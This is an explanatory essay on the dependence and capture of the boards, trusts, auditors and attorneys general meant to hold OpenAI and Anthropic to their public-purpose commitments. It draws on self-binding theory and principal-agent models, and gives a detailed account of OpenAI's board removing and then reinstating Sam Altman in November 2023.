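# Capture and dependence of the boards, trusts and auditors that hold AI companies to their commitments

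## What self-binding is and why it needs an outside enforcer

Some of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have promised to put a public purpose ahead of profit, and have given people outside their management legal powers to hold them to it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Outside auditors and testers examine some of what both companies do, and the attorneys general of two US states supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. All of these are enforcers, meaning people or bodies that can make another party keep its commitments.

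An enforcer depends on a company's executives, staff or investors when they control something it needs. A director needs to find out what the engineers have built, an auditor needs access and a fee, and either may hope to keep the post next year. Capture goes further than dependence, because the enforcer acts in the interest of those people instead of checking them. The best-known case is OpenAI's removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which the company reversed within days. Economists and political theorists have studied why anyone should need someone else's help to keep their own promises since long before AI companies existed.

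### Tying one's own hands

Self-binding, or precommitment, is the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster's term for acting now to make a later choice harder or less attractive, because one expects to be tempted. The stock example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to add more rope if he begs for release. Elster used the story as a model of human behavior in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses has himself tied up because he knows he can't listen and sail on, as a perfectly rational man could.

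Elster set conditions for self-binding, and two of them matter a good deal for companies. The act must start some process in the outside world, so merely deciding does not count. It must also take something away, so an act that leaves every earlier option open binds nobody. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), Elster describes how people bind themselves by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying access to it, or arranging not to know that it exists.

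The economist Thomas Schelling approached the same subject through smoking, dieting and alarm clocks. Schelling (1980) wrote in *The intimate contest for self-command* that people sometimes act as if they had two selves, one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. One of his examples is the Christmas savings account, which locks up weekly deposits until November. Customers accept a lower interest rate because the bank protects the money from the customers themselves. This problem doesn't arise just because a person's wishes change during the day. Someone who will want to watch tonight's film, and is content to want it, books a hotel room with a television. Schelling was interested in the guest who knows he will want to watch it and for that reason asks for a room without one.

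Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, argues that a decision can itself give someone a reason to stick to it. His Ulysses is an office worker who resolves to walk past a bar where his friends are drinking. If he distrusts the judgment he will have at the door, his earlier decision gives him a reason to keep walking, and a sensible planner does not reopen a plan without new information. That seems right in many such cases, though Verbeek leaves aside the Ulysses who expects his will to fail. The argument helps less with an AI company, because there is always new information in AI, and the people who want to reopen the plan also decide what counts as new.

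In another of Verbeek's examples, an eleven-year-old boy thinks girls are repulsive but can see from watching older boys that he will soon think otherwise. He has no reason to bind himself, because what is good for him will really have changed. Founders who expect their successors to care more about revenue need to decide whether that would be a temptation, like the Sirens' song, or a change like the boy's.

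### A smoker's deposit

Suppose a smoker resolves on Sunday to quit, knowing that she will want a cigarette on Thursday. If she promises only herself, she can release herself from the promise, and on Thursday she will. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, finds the same principle in contract law, where a vow to oneself has no legal standing because a promise needs somebody else to receive it.

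So she bets $500 with someone. If the other person is a real friend, Schelling observes, she is staking respect more than money. If it is a stranger and the sum is large, she can probably refuse to pay, because no court will enforce the bet. He suggests surrendering the money to a third party.

She therefore deposits the $500 with a referee and agrees to a weekly saliva test for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. The referee returns the money if she passes for twelve weeks and sends it to a charity if she fails once. When she wants to smoke on Thursday, she now faces a penalty she set on Sunday. She no longer holds the money, the test result doesn't depend on her word, and the referee gains nothing whether she passes or fails.

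The smoker's arrangement with her referee can easily fail. If she takes the samples at home, alone, he sees only the ones she chooses to send him. If he is her lodger, he will worry about his rent when he judges her. If she can replace him in week three, she will look for someone more lenient, and he will know it. If he receives the money she forfeits, he has a reason to report smoking that didn't happen.

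Schelling thought it basic that somebody must also have an interest in enforcing a commitment. A lender will pursue a defaulting borrower without being prompted by the state. If a man vows to do twenty push-ups before breakfast and doesn't, nobody else loses anything, so nobody has a reason to hold him to it. A company's promise to serve humanity is closer to the push-ups than to the loan. Investors will sue over lost money, but the members of the public whom the promise was supposed to benefit mostly have no contract and no standing in court.

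### A rule or a judge

In week five the smoker's doctor gives her nicotine patches, and her test comes back positive although she hasn't smoked. Under a fixed rule she loses $500. A referee with discretion would look at the prescription and excuse her, but the next week he might also accept a sad story as an excuse.

*Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (Schelling, 1984) recommends that people policing themselves use bright lines, clear definitions and no exceptions. In an earlier lecture, Schelling raises a problem with commitments that allow no exceptions. A man who has arranged to forfeit money if he smokes may learn that he is dying anyway, or somebody may invent harmless tobacco. He would then need a way out of a commitment he designed to have none, and it would have to be one he could not abuse when he simply wanted to smoke. Schelling does not solve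 this problem.

Self-binding is hardest to enforce in psychiatry. Under what is now called a Ulysses contract, a patient with recurring episodes of illness authorizes a psychiatrist, while she is well, to commit her to hospital during the next episode even if she refuses. During that episode she may say, lucidly, that she has changed her mind. No laboratory test can settle whether the illness is the reason, so the psychiatrist has to judge, even though the person who gave him the authority is now asking for it back. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) puts the problem to his graduate students by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

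The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejected the idea that a nation ties itself to the mast by adopting a constitution with a supreme court. Ulysses' crew carry out exact instructions, he argued, whereas judges interpret abstract principles and use their own judgment. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) concedes the difference but argues that the idea of precommitment can still apply. One reason it gives is that binding can make sense even if nobody is bewitched, as long as one procedure is more likely than another to reach correct decisions. Applied to a company, the claim would be that directors without shares are more likely to judge the release of a dangerous product correctly than executives whose wealth depends on it. That may well be true, but the case for binding then rests on evidence about who judges better rather than on weakness of will.

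Kis also holds that whoever hands over such authority must keep some adequate form of control over the recipient, or the arrangement stops being self-government. This control is a safeguard in a democracy but creates a problem at an AI company. OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, is as abstract as anything in a constitution, so whoever enforces it must exercise judgment. But the party that hands over the authority is also the one whose later choices the enforcer should limit (the bound party), and it could use any control it keeps to capture the enforcer.

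### Binding oneself and binding others

Elster came to think that he had stretched the self-binding metaphor too far. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to *Ulysses Unbound*, he credits this change of mind to his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that people in politics try to bind only others, never themselves. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

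*Ulises revisitado*, an essay on constitutions by Elster in Spanish translation, makes the argument more fully. In 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the French constituent assembly was sitting. The assembly won, and its constitution of 1791 barred the king from stationing soldiers within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature asked for or authorized them. The king had no say in the clause, so it was a restraint imposed by his opponents rather than self-binding. Similarly, suppose 51 percent of a constituent assembly favour strong property rights and fear that they will soon be outnumbered. They write the rights into the constitution and require a two-thirds vote to change them. The majority has then bound the current minority and everyone who comes later, although the rule looks like self-restraint.

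In one genuine case of self-binding, Hungary's assembly of 1989–90 created a constitutional court that could strike down parliament's own laws. Romania's assembly created a court in 1991, but parliament could set aside its decisions. A rule like Romania's is an override, which lets shareholders or others change or end an enforcer's powers without the enforcer's consent. India's parliament has achieved much the same by amending the constitution when the supreme court struck down its statutes. Elster considers this perfectly legal but still a violation of constitutionalism.

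An AI company is in one respect better placed than a nation to bind itself, because courts, regulators and trustees stand outside it. An individual can bind himself through institutions beyond his control, such as a bank that will not release money for a year, but Elster notes that almost nothing stands outside a whole society. People also join a company by choice. An investor who buys shares knowing that a trust elects the board has accepted that arrangement and, presumably, paid a price that reflects it.

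Once a company is a few years old, its self-binding looks in most other respects like binding others. Founders leave or change their minds. Most of the staff arrive after the founders have fixed the structure, and their shares may rise in value if somebody loosens it. Later investors never felt the original worry. Schelling remarks that when we hold a drunk friend to his earlier request, we owe this to the sober friend to whom we must explain ourselves tomorrow. Ulysses, likewise, can thank his crew once he is past the island. But a company's temptation to loosen its commitments doesn't end, and its enforcer increasingly has to answer to people who never asked for the company to be bound.

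### The enforcers and the legal forms they sit in

In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, OpenAI's business, are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This form allows directors to give up profit but does little to make them, because under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the stock can sue over that balance (at a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less). Any stronger constraint on directors has to come from an enforcer.

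OpenAI's enforcer is a nonprofit board. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors usually choose their own successors. A mission board is a nonprofit board that has a legal duty to a purpose other than profit and also controls a business. The OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group since October 2025 and can appoint and remove the Group's directors. A safety committee of the Foundation can also halt the release of a model, which is close to a veto. The same nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, under an earlier structure in which it sat directly above the business.

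In a trust, trustees hold property that they do not benefit from and must use it as the trust's terms direct. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of share whose only value is its votes, which elect a majority of the directors. The trustees do not run the company and have no stake in its profits. They influence it by choosing directors, who owe the corporation the same duties as any other directors.

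Outside auditors inspect a company and report what they find. Traditional auditors check accounts, but at AI companies the term also covers specialists, such as the nonprofit METR, who test models for dangerous abilities or review safety procedures. Auditors cannot elect directors or stop a release. Their findings have force only if a law, a contract or a mission board imposes consequences, or if publication embarrasses the company. They usually have access because the company grants it.

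A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue when a charity's directors stray from its purpose. American states give attorneys general this role because charities have no owners to complain and members of the public generally cannot bring such a case. An attorney general can demand documents, challenge the use of charitable assets and ask a court to remove directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed its 2025 restructuring and attached conditions before letting it go ahead. Anthropic is not a charity, and no attorney general has the same power over it.

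## How an outside enforcer comes to depend on the firm

Economists have simple models of three ways dependence can weaken a person whose job is to check others. The person may find a problem and keep quiet about it, may know too little to disagree, or may have their powers taken back by whoever granted them.

### The price of silence

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) describes an organization with three levels. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor to watch him. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the agent wants hidden. He cannot forge evidence, but he can suppress it, and the agent can offer him something to do so. Tirole argued that such deals can greatly reduce how hard supervisors look and how much anyone tells the people above. At an AI company, the agent would be the management, the supervisor would be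 a director, trustee or auditor, and the principal would be the public that the mission is supposed to benefit.

Let Δ be what the agent gains if the evidence stays hidden. Let s be the amount by which the supervisor is better off reporting the evidence than suppressing it, leaving aside anything the agent gives him. Finally, let k be the fraction of each dollar spent on favours that reaches the supervisor as something he values. The agent will spend up to Δ, so the most the supervisor can get for his silence is k times Δ. He reports honestly only if

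s ≥ k × Δ

An arrangement is collusion-proof if it meets this condition for everything the supervisor might find. In Tirole's first version, favours pass without loss, so k is 1. He and others later allowed for some loss.

Suppose an outside tester with a $2 million contract finds that a company's new model gives amateurs real help with dangerous pathogens. Reporting this would delay the release by three months and cost the company $500 million. The company can't easily reward the tester for silence, because cash would be a crime and no court will enforce a secret deal, so only 2 percent of what it spends benefits the tester. Even so, it can make silence worth $10 million to the tester, five times the tester's fee. If honest reporting earns the tester $1 million in reputation and nothing else, it will report only if the share that benefits it is 0.2 percent or less. If the company and its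 stake in concealment then grow tenfold while the reputational reward stays at $1 million, the limit falls to 0.02 percent. The reward may grow too, but probably not tenfold.

A company can offer an enforcer favours other than money. It can give a research group early access to its next model, which the group may want more than cash, or it can renew a director's seat or hire him later. Often the company doesn't have to offer anything. A tester who has watched it drop a critical predecessor can work out the consequences of an unfavourable report. If the tester expects such a report to lose a $2 million renewal and gain $1 million in reputation, then s is minus $1 million, and the tester will keep quiet. Years of working together also tend to raise k, since people who trust each other can exchange favours that they could not write into a contract.

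Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, consider an earlier deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. That condition is hard to meet when a supervisor is checking whether an advanced AI model has a dangerous ability. Not looking is probably the easier kind of capture to fall into, because a director who asks few questions tells no lies and leaves no record of having hidden anything.

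The principal can outbid the agent, and in the example a $10 million reward for reporting would be enough. If such findings turn up in one test out of ten, the reward costs $1 million per test on average, and the basic fee could fall from $2 million to $1 million to offset it. Tirole showed that if the supervisor doesn't mind risk, the principal can keep him honest this way at no extra cost. If he can't bear any risk, his information becomes useless to her. Real testers have salaries to pay, and they would want extra money for accepting such an uncertain income.

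A reward for bad news has a worse defect when evidence is a matter of judgment, because a tester, unlike the supervisor in the model, could talk itself into seeing danger everywhere. The smoker's referee might do the same if he kept the money she forfeited. A penalty for concealment avoids paying anyone to raise an alarm. If a court would make the tester pay $50 million for suppressing a finding, and the truth comes out one time in five, suppression costs the tester $10 million on average. But a tester that lives on $2 million contracts doesn't have $50 million, so it could lose only what it has.

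### Approving what one cannot check

In most disagreements between a board and its executives, management prefers one plan, another would better serve the board's purpose, and the board can't tell. Most don't involve hidden evidence of wrongdoing. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

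In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look alike until somebody studies them. Each would prefer a particular project, and at least one would be very bad for the superior. If she has studied them, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate has, she approves whatever he proposes, because his favourite is worth something to her and a guess of her own might be terrible. She can overrule him at any time, but while she is uninformed he has the real authority. Her expected payoff is

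E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

Here B is the value she gets from her favourite project, and α is the share of B she gets, on average, from his favourite project. E is the probability that she is informed, e is the probability that he is, and g(E) is her cost of informing herself.

Suppose the superior is a mission board, the subordinate is a chief executive, and they face a series of decisions about releasing models. A decision made as an informed board would make it is worth 100 to the mission, and the executive's preferred choice is worth 60 on average. The executive knows the facts 90 percent of the time and the board 20 percent. The board formally controls every decision, but it gets its own choice in only 20 percent of them. It approves the executive's choice in another 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), and in the remaining 8 percent neither knows enough to act. The average value to the mission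 is therefore 20 + 43.2, or 63.2, before subtracting the effort the board spends informing itself.

The more the board trusts the executive, the less it gains from further study. In this example, one more percentage point of E is worth 0.46 to the board, but it would be worth only 0.19 if the executive's choices were worth 90 instead of 60. A trusting board therefore studies less, which is sensible if the executive deserves the trust but otherwise gives up the board's best chance of discovering that he doesn't.

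Aghion and Tirole show that real authority passes to subordinates more easily when the superior has too much to oversee or too little time. When a product has a short life, the superior investigates briefly or not at all, and boards are in that position at companies that replace their models every few months. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who start work only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. An executive may also want to present a plan late if the board would dislike it, though the delay could make the board suspicious. Adding directors doesn't necessarily help, since each may leave the studying to the others.

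Formal authority can also reduce what a board hears. The subordinate wants his superior to be informed only if the share of his benefit that he keeps when she gets her way is larger than e, his own chance of being informed. If the executive in the example would keep 60 percent, he does better to tell the board as little as possible, because that share is less than his 0.9 chance of being informed. An executive whom nobody could overrule would want a well-informed board, because it might notice a good option he had missed. Giving a board stronger legal powers over a management that disagrees with it may therefore leave the board knowing less.

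There is a reasonable argument for a deferential board. When a superior studies more projects, she overrules more proposals, and her subordinate puts less work into finding good ones. Tax inspection is different, because everyone knows in advance what cheating is, so checking more returns reduces it. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to give a superior more subordinates than she can properly watch, since this convinces them that she won't interfere. That may well be right for an ordinary business. But a mission board exists partly to stop things, so it should worry less than an ordinary business about discouraging initiative and more about losing control.

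Approving a plan one can't assess makes sense only if the plan the subordinate prefers is never worse than doing nothing, and that assumption is doubtful for a company building dangerous technology. Aghion and Tirole mention a partial remedy. If some projects would do real damage, and the subordinate can prove that his isn't one of them, the superior can refuse everything until he does. A board that can't assess the company's plans but has a veto can then demand proof of safety instead of having to find proof of danger itself. This works only if such proof exists and the board is willing to keep refusing without it.

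### Taking the power back

Both models assume that the principal wants the truth and keeps the supervisor in place. A company that binds itself expects to stop wanting these things. Economists faced the same problem with central banks. A government promises low inflation, but once employers and unions have set wages on that basis, it is tempted to create money to raise employment. People foresee this and stop believing the promise. The popular remedy was to give the decision to an independent central banker who did not share the temptation.

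McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the problem. Suppose the contract lets the government cut the banker's pay when inflation is high. In a year when the government wants some inflation, it has no reason to make the cut. The weakness lies in the bank and the government taken together, so handing a decision from one to the other doesn't remove it. McCallum also argued that a central bank could avoid the inflationary habit without any binding device, so he wasn't claiming that broken promises are inevitable. His objection applies to the claim that delegation makes an unreliable promise reliable.

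The problem is much the same at AI companies. If executives and investors created a trust because they expected to be tempted to break the company's commitments, but can abolish it when they are, the trust restrains them only as long as they resist abolishing it.

The usual reply is that taking the power back costs something. Let G be what the bound party would gain by removing the enforcer, and c the cost of removing it. The enforcer survives as long as

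G ≤ c

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, modeled a government that faces a "reappointment cost" if it reverses its delegation of monetary policy. If reversal is free, delegation adds no credibility. If reversal is costly, inflation in a one-off encounter falls, but it disappears only if the government cares about nothing except the reappointment cost. Jensen also found that such costs make the best policy less credible, presumably because a government keeps its word partly from fear of the consequences of losing its reputation, and a half-effective safeguard makes them less frightening. If so, a company with a weak trust could end up taking its own promises less seriously than a company with none.

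Suppose shareholders could abolish a company's trust at a total cost of $1 billion in lawsuits, resignations and lost customers. In the first year, the directors elected by the trust insist on a delay that costs shareholders $300 million, and shareholders reluctantly accept it. If the cost of a similar delay doubles each year while the trust and its rules stay the same, it reaches $600 million in the second year and $1.2 billion in the third, when abolishing the trust would cost shareholders less than the delay.

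Aghion and Tirole describe the same arrangement from the delegator's side and call it contingent delegation. A superior lets a subordinate act but keeps the right to intervene at a high cost, which she uses only when a lot is at stake. They compare this to impeaching a president or taking over a company. This suits a superior, who can save her interventions for the decisions that matter most to her, but it works against a company that meant to bind itself, because the enforcer wins the small disputes and loses the big ones. An enforcer that understands this can avoid removal by never asking for more than c, and its untroubled record will make it look independent.

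The size of c depends partly on the procedure for changing the rules. Drazen's textbook *Political Economy in Macroeconomics* ranks constitutions above ordinary laws because they are much harder to change. The corporate equivalents run from a policy that a board can rewrite in an afternoon to a charter that only a large majority of votes can amend. The value of c also rises if somebody outside the company, such as an attorney general, must agree to the change or can sue over it.

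Custom can protect an enforcer's independence as much as law can. Drazen gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, whose independence rests on a strong norm rather than a formal guarantee. A norm protects an enforcer only if employees, customers or voters would notice a breach and act on it. Removing an enforcer may also require compensation, and Aghion and Tirole count golden parachutes, the large payments departing executives receive, among the costs of regaining control. Such payments protect the enforcer less than they seem to, because a trustee who would be well paid to leave has less reason to resist.

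A company can more easily make it expensive to abolish a trust than to break the promise itself. Nobody can specify in advance which future models will be too dangerous to release, so a court would struggle to say when the company had broken its word, whereas anyone can see that shareholders have dissolved a trust. Delegation does relocate the problem, as McCallum said, but it can move it to a place where outsiders can recognize and punish a breach.

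### Five forms of dependence

An enforcer at an AI company may need five things that the company's executives, staff or investors control.

1. It needs information about what the company has built and how risky it is, and most of this comes from the executives and engineers whose decisions it reviews.
2. It needs the staff to stay. If a dismissed executive can take them elsewhere, the enforcer pays the cost of using its own power.
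3. Its members need their seats. Whoever chooses directors can pick people who already agree with management, or who know whom to thank.
4. It needs its rules to survive, and shareholders or directors may be able to amend them over its objection.
5. It needs pay and access. A company that admits an auditor this year and pays its fee can decline to do either next year.

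## OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman and reverses itself, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

Those involved said little in public at the time. Much of the detail came out in 2025 and 2026, when several of them testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who put $38 million into the organization in its first years, accused Altman and a deputy of turning to moneymaking behind his back. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not have to decide whose account of the crisis was right.

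### A majority of four

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a business that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled both organizations. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023, but it had only a minority stake in the business and no seat on the board. Most directors were independent, and those directors held no equity in OpenAI.

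The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so a majority meant five. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left during the year, and nobody had replaced them by November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, held two of the six remaining seats. The others belonged to Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. A majority now meant four, so these four directors could remove Altman or Brockman from the board if they all agreed.

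Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of directors created that majority. So the board was able to act against its chief executive partly because three of its seats were empty. All four of the other directors had to agree, and they weren't old allies. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea.

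The three outsiders had complaints of their own about what Altman hadn't told them, and after some discussion they asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outsiders, by disappearing email, because he feared leaks. He believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to end them.

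### From Friday to Tuesday night

The four directors signed a document on Thursday 16 November that dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Altman on a video call at about noon on Friday, San Francisco time, and announced the decision publicly half an hour later. They wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities, but they gave no example. They also wrote that Brockman would lose the chair but keep his job, and that they anticipated "a seamless transition".

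Brockman resigned within hours (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers followed him the same day (SiliconANGLE, 2023): Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Szymon Sidor, who had been there seven years; and Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated potential risks from AI. Madry's job was about as close to the board's purpose as any in the company, and he left in support of Altman. Sutskever later said he hadn't expected employees to cheer, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

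By Saturday, investors were working to bring Altman back. They reportedly included Microsoft and the venture firms Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia. Thrive was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal had put the sale at risk. None of these investors had a vote on the board. Microsoft also prepared for the possibility that Altman would not get his job back. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that within 24 hours of the dismissal the company had a plan to absorb OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff into an organization that Microsoft controlled, The American Bazaar reported. In a video deposition covered by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said she had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

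On Saturday the directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Saturday or Sunday they also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who was on the call, didn't know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. He testified that the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised, but according to other accounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to negotiate.

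OpenAI's own executives put the most pressure on the board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain the dismissal or resign, and threatened that the executive team would quit if they did neither. Sutskever remembered the executives arguing that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

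On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati told D'Angelo that she intended to rehire them both, but the board decided to replace her. After two technology executives reportedly turned the job down, it appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. In a statement, the directors stood by the dismissal and added that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

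Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, which Field reviewed when they became trial exhibits. Around 2:30 a.m., Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and Murati answered that it was very bad. He offered to walk away if that would help. She told him that the directors had taken her through all their reasons and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. Altman was puzzled, because the directors had been telling him all weekend that they wanted him back.

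Microsoft's offer became public on Monday 20 November. Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and every OpenAI employee could have a job with them. OpenAI's staff were signing a letter threatening to take up the offer unless the directors resigned. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatures from a staff of 700 that day. The final count usually given is 745 out of about 770, or 97 percent, though Field puts it above 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he had never intended to harm OpenAI. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) reported that Nadella signaled on Monday evening that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance.

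The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November, though many accounts date the return to the 22nd. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman came back with him, but neither regained his board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman also agreed to an internal investigation. He seems to have dropped the condition, reported during the weekend's talks, that the board clear him of wrongdoing before he returned.

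On paper, this was a compromise. One of the four directors kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board, and his conduct would be investigated. The following March, the investigation ended and Altman rejoined the board, leaving only the first concession in place.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board and OpenAI executives. They found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

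The lawyers traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. They found that it was not caused by concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. They concluded that the directors had explained their reasons accurately on 17 November, but criticized them for acting on a shortened timetable, without telling important parties in advance, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had believed that the dismissal would ease management problems and had not anticipated that it would destabilize the company.

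All this comes from a summary of a few paragraphs that OpenAI posted on 8 March 2024, when it announced that Altman would rejoin the board. The company has not published a full report. Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings about the details, but someone involved in the investigation disputed his account. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that the summary didn't explain what caused the loss of trust. She also took WilmerHale to mean that the board should not have fired Altman, which goes further than its wording. Few dismissed chief executives have done something that left their boards no choice. The lawyers found that the directors were free to dismiss Altman or keep him, which doesn't settle whether dismissing him was wise.

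It is hard to know how much weight the review deserves. Taylor and Summers had joined the board through the same agreement that reinstated Altman, and they used the review to recommend that the board endorse that agreement. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence but was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Publishing the evidence would have let outsiders form their own view.

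Testimony in 2026 supplied some of what the summary left out. McCauley told the court that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust" what Altman was telling them. Toner described a pattern of deceit, resistance to the board's oversight and manipulation of its processes. Murati worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), though she described her concerns as entirely about management. Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal", Quartz (2026) reported, and testified that the directors had offered little justification beyond saying he hadn't been forthcoming with them.

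WilmerHale found that concerns about safety weren't behind the dismissal, though some of the alleged deceptions were about safety procedures. Both can be true if the directors objected to being misled, whatever the subject, and had not concluded that a particular product was dangerous. A board that exists to keep AI safe would still have good reason to care whether the safety reports it receives are true.

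### Why the directors gave way

Stokel-Walker (2026) observed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that what drove these events was still in dispute three years later. The directors may have lost because they prepared badly and explained themselves even worse, because their case against Altman was weak, or because nobody in their position could have used the board's power.

There is plenty of evidence that the removal was poorly prepared. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he knew of no attempt to follow this up. The memo also included claims, based only on Murati's word, about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to check with the people concerned, and that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters.

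The directors' most damaging oversight was probably failing to make sure that Murati would defend their decision. She had supplied much of the evidence, and they were about to put her in charge of the company. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

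The board's secrecy before the dismissal was defensible, since Sutskever expected Altman to thwart the plan if he found out, but its silence afterwards is harder to defend. Nadella testified that the directors never explained the dismissal to him, and The American Bazaar quoted him calling the affair "amateur city". The employees complained in their letter about how the board had dismissed Altman. The directors may have stayed silent to protect Murati as a source, but if so, they were protecting someone who was working to undo their decision.

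A fuller public explanation of the directors' reasons would probably not have prevented the reversal. Murati and Sutskever knew those reasons better than anyone else at the company, yet by Monday both had signed the letter that called for the directors to go. Murati had helped to supply the reasons, and the directors went through them with her again on Sunday night. Sutskever had written them down at length. An explanation might have had more effect on ordinary employees. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much she had contributed to the dismissal, and some of them might have hesitated before signing if they had known.

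The case against Altman had weaknesses. Much of it was secondhand and came through one executive, Mira Murati. Ilya Sutskever, who compiled most of it, had his own quarrel with Altman, who had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role in October. One complaint in the memo was that Altman had told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. But Murati stood by her criticisms under oath more than two years later. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify about nonprofit governance, told the jury that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. He said it should not tolerate one who fails to give it complete and reliable information, if that was what had happened.

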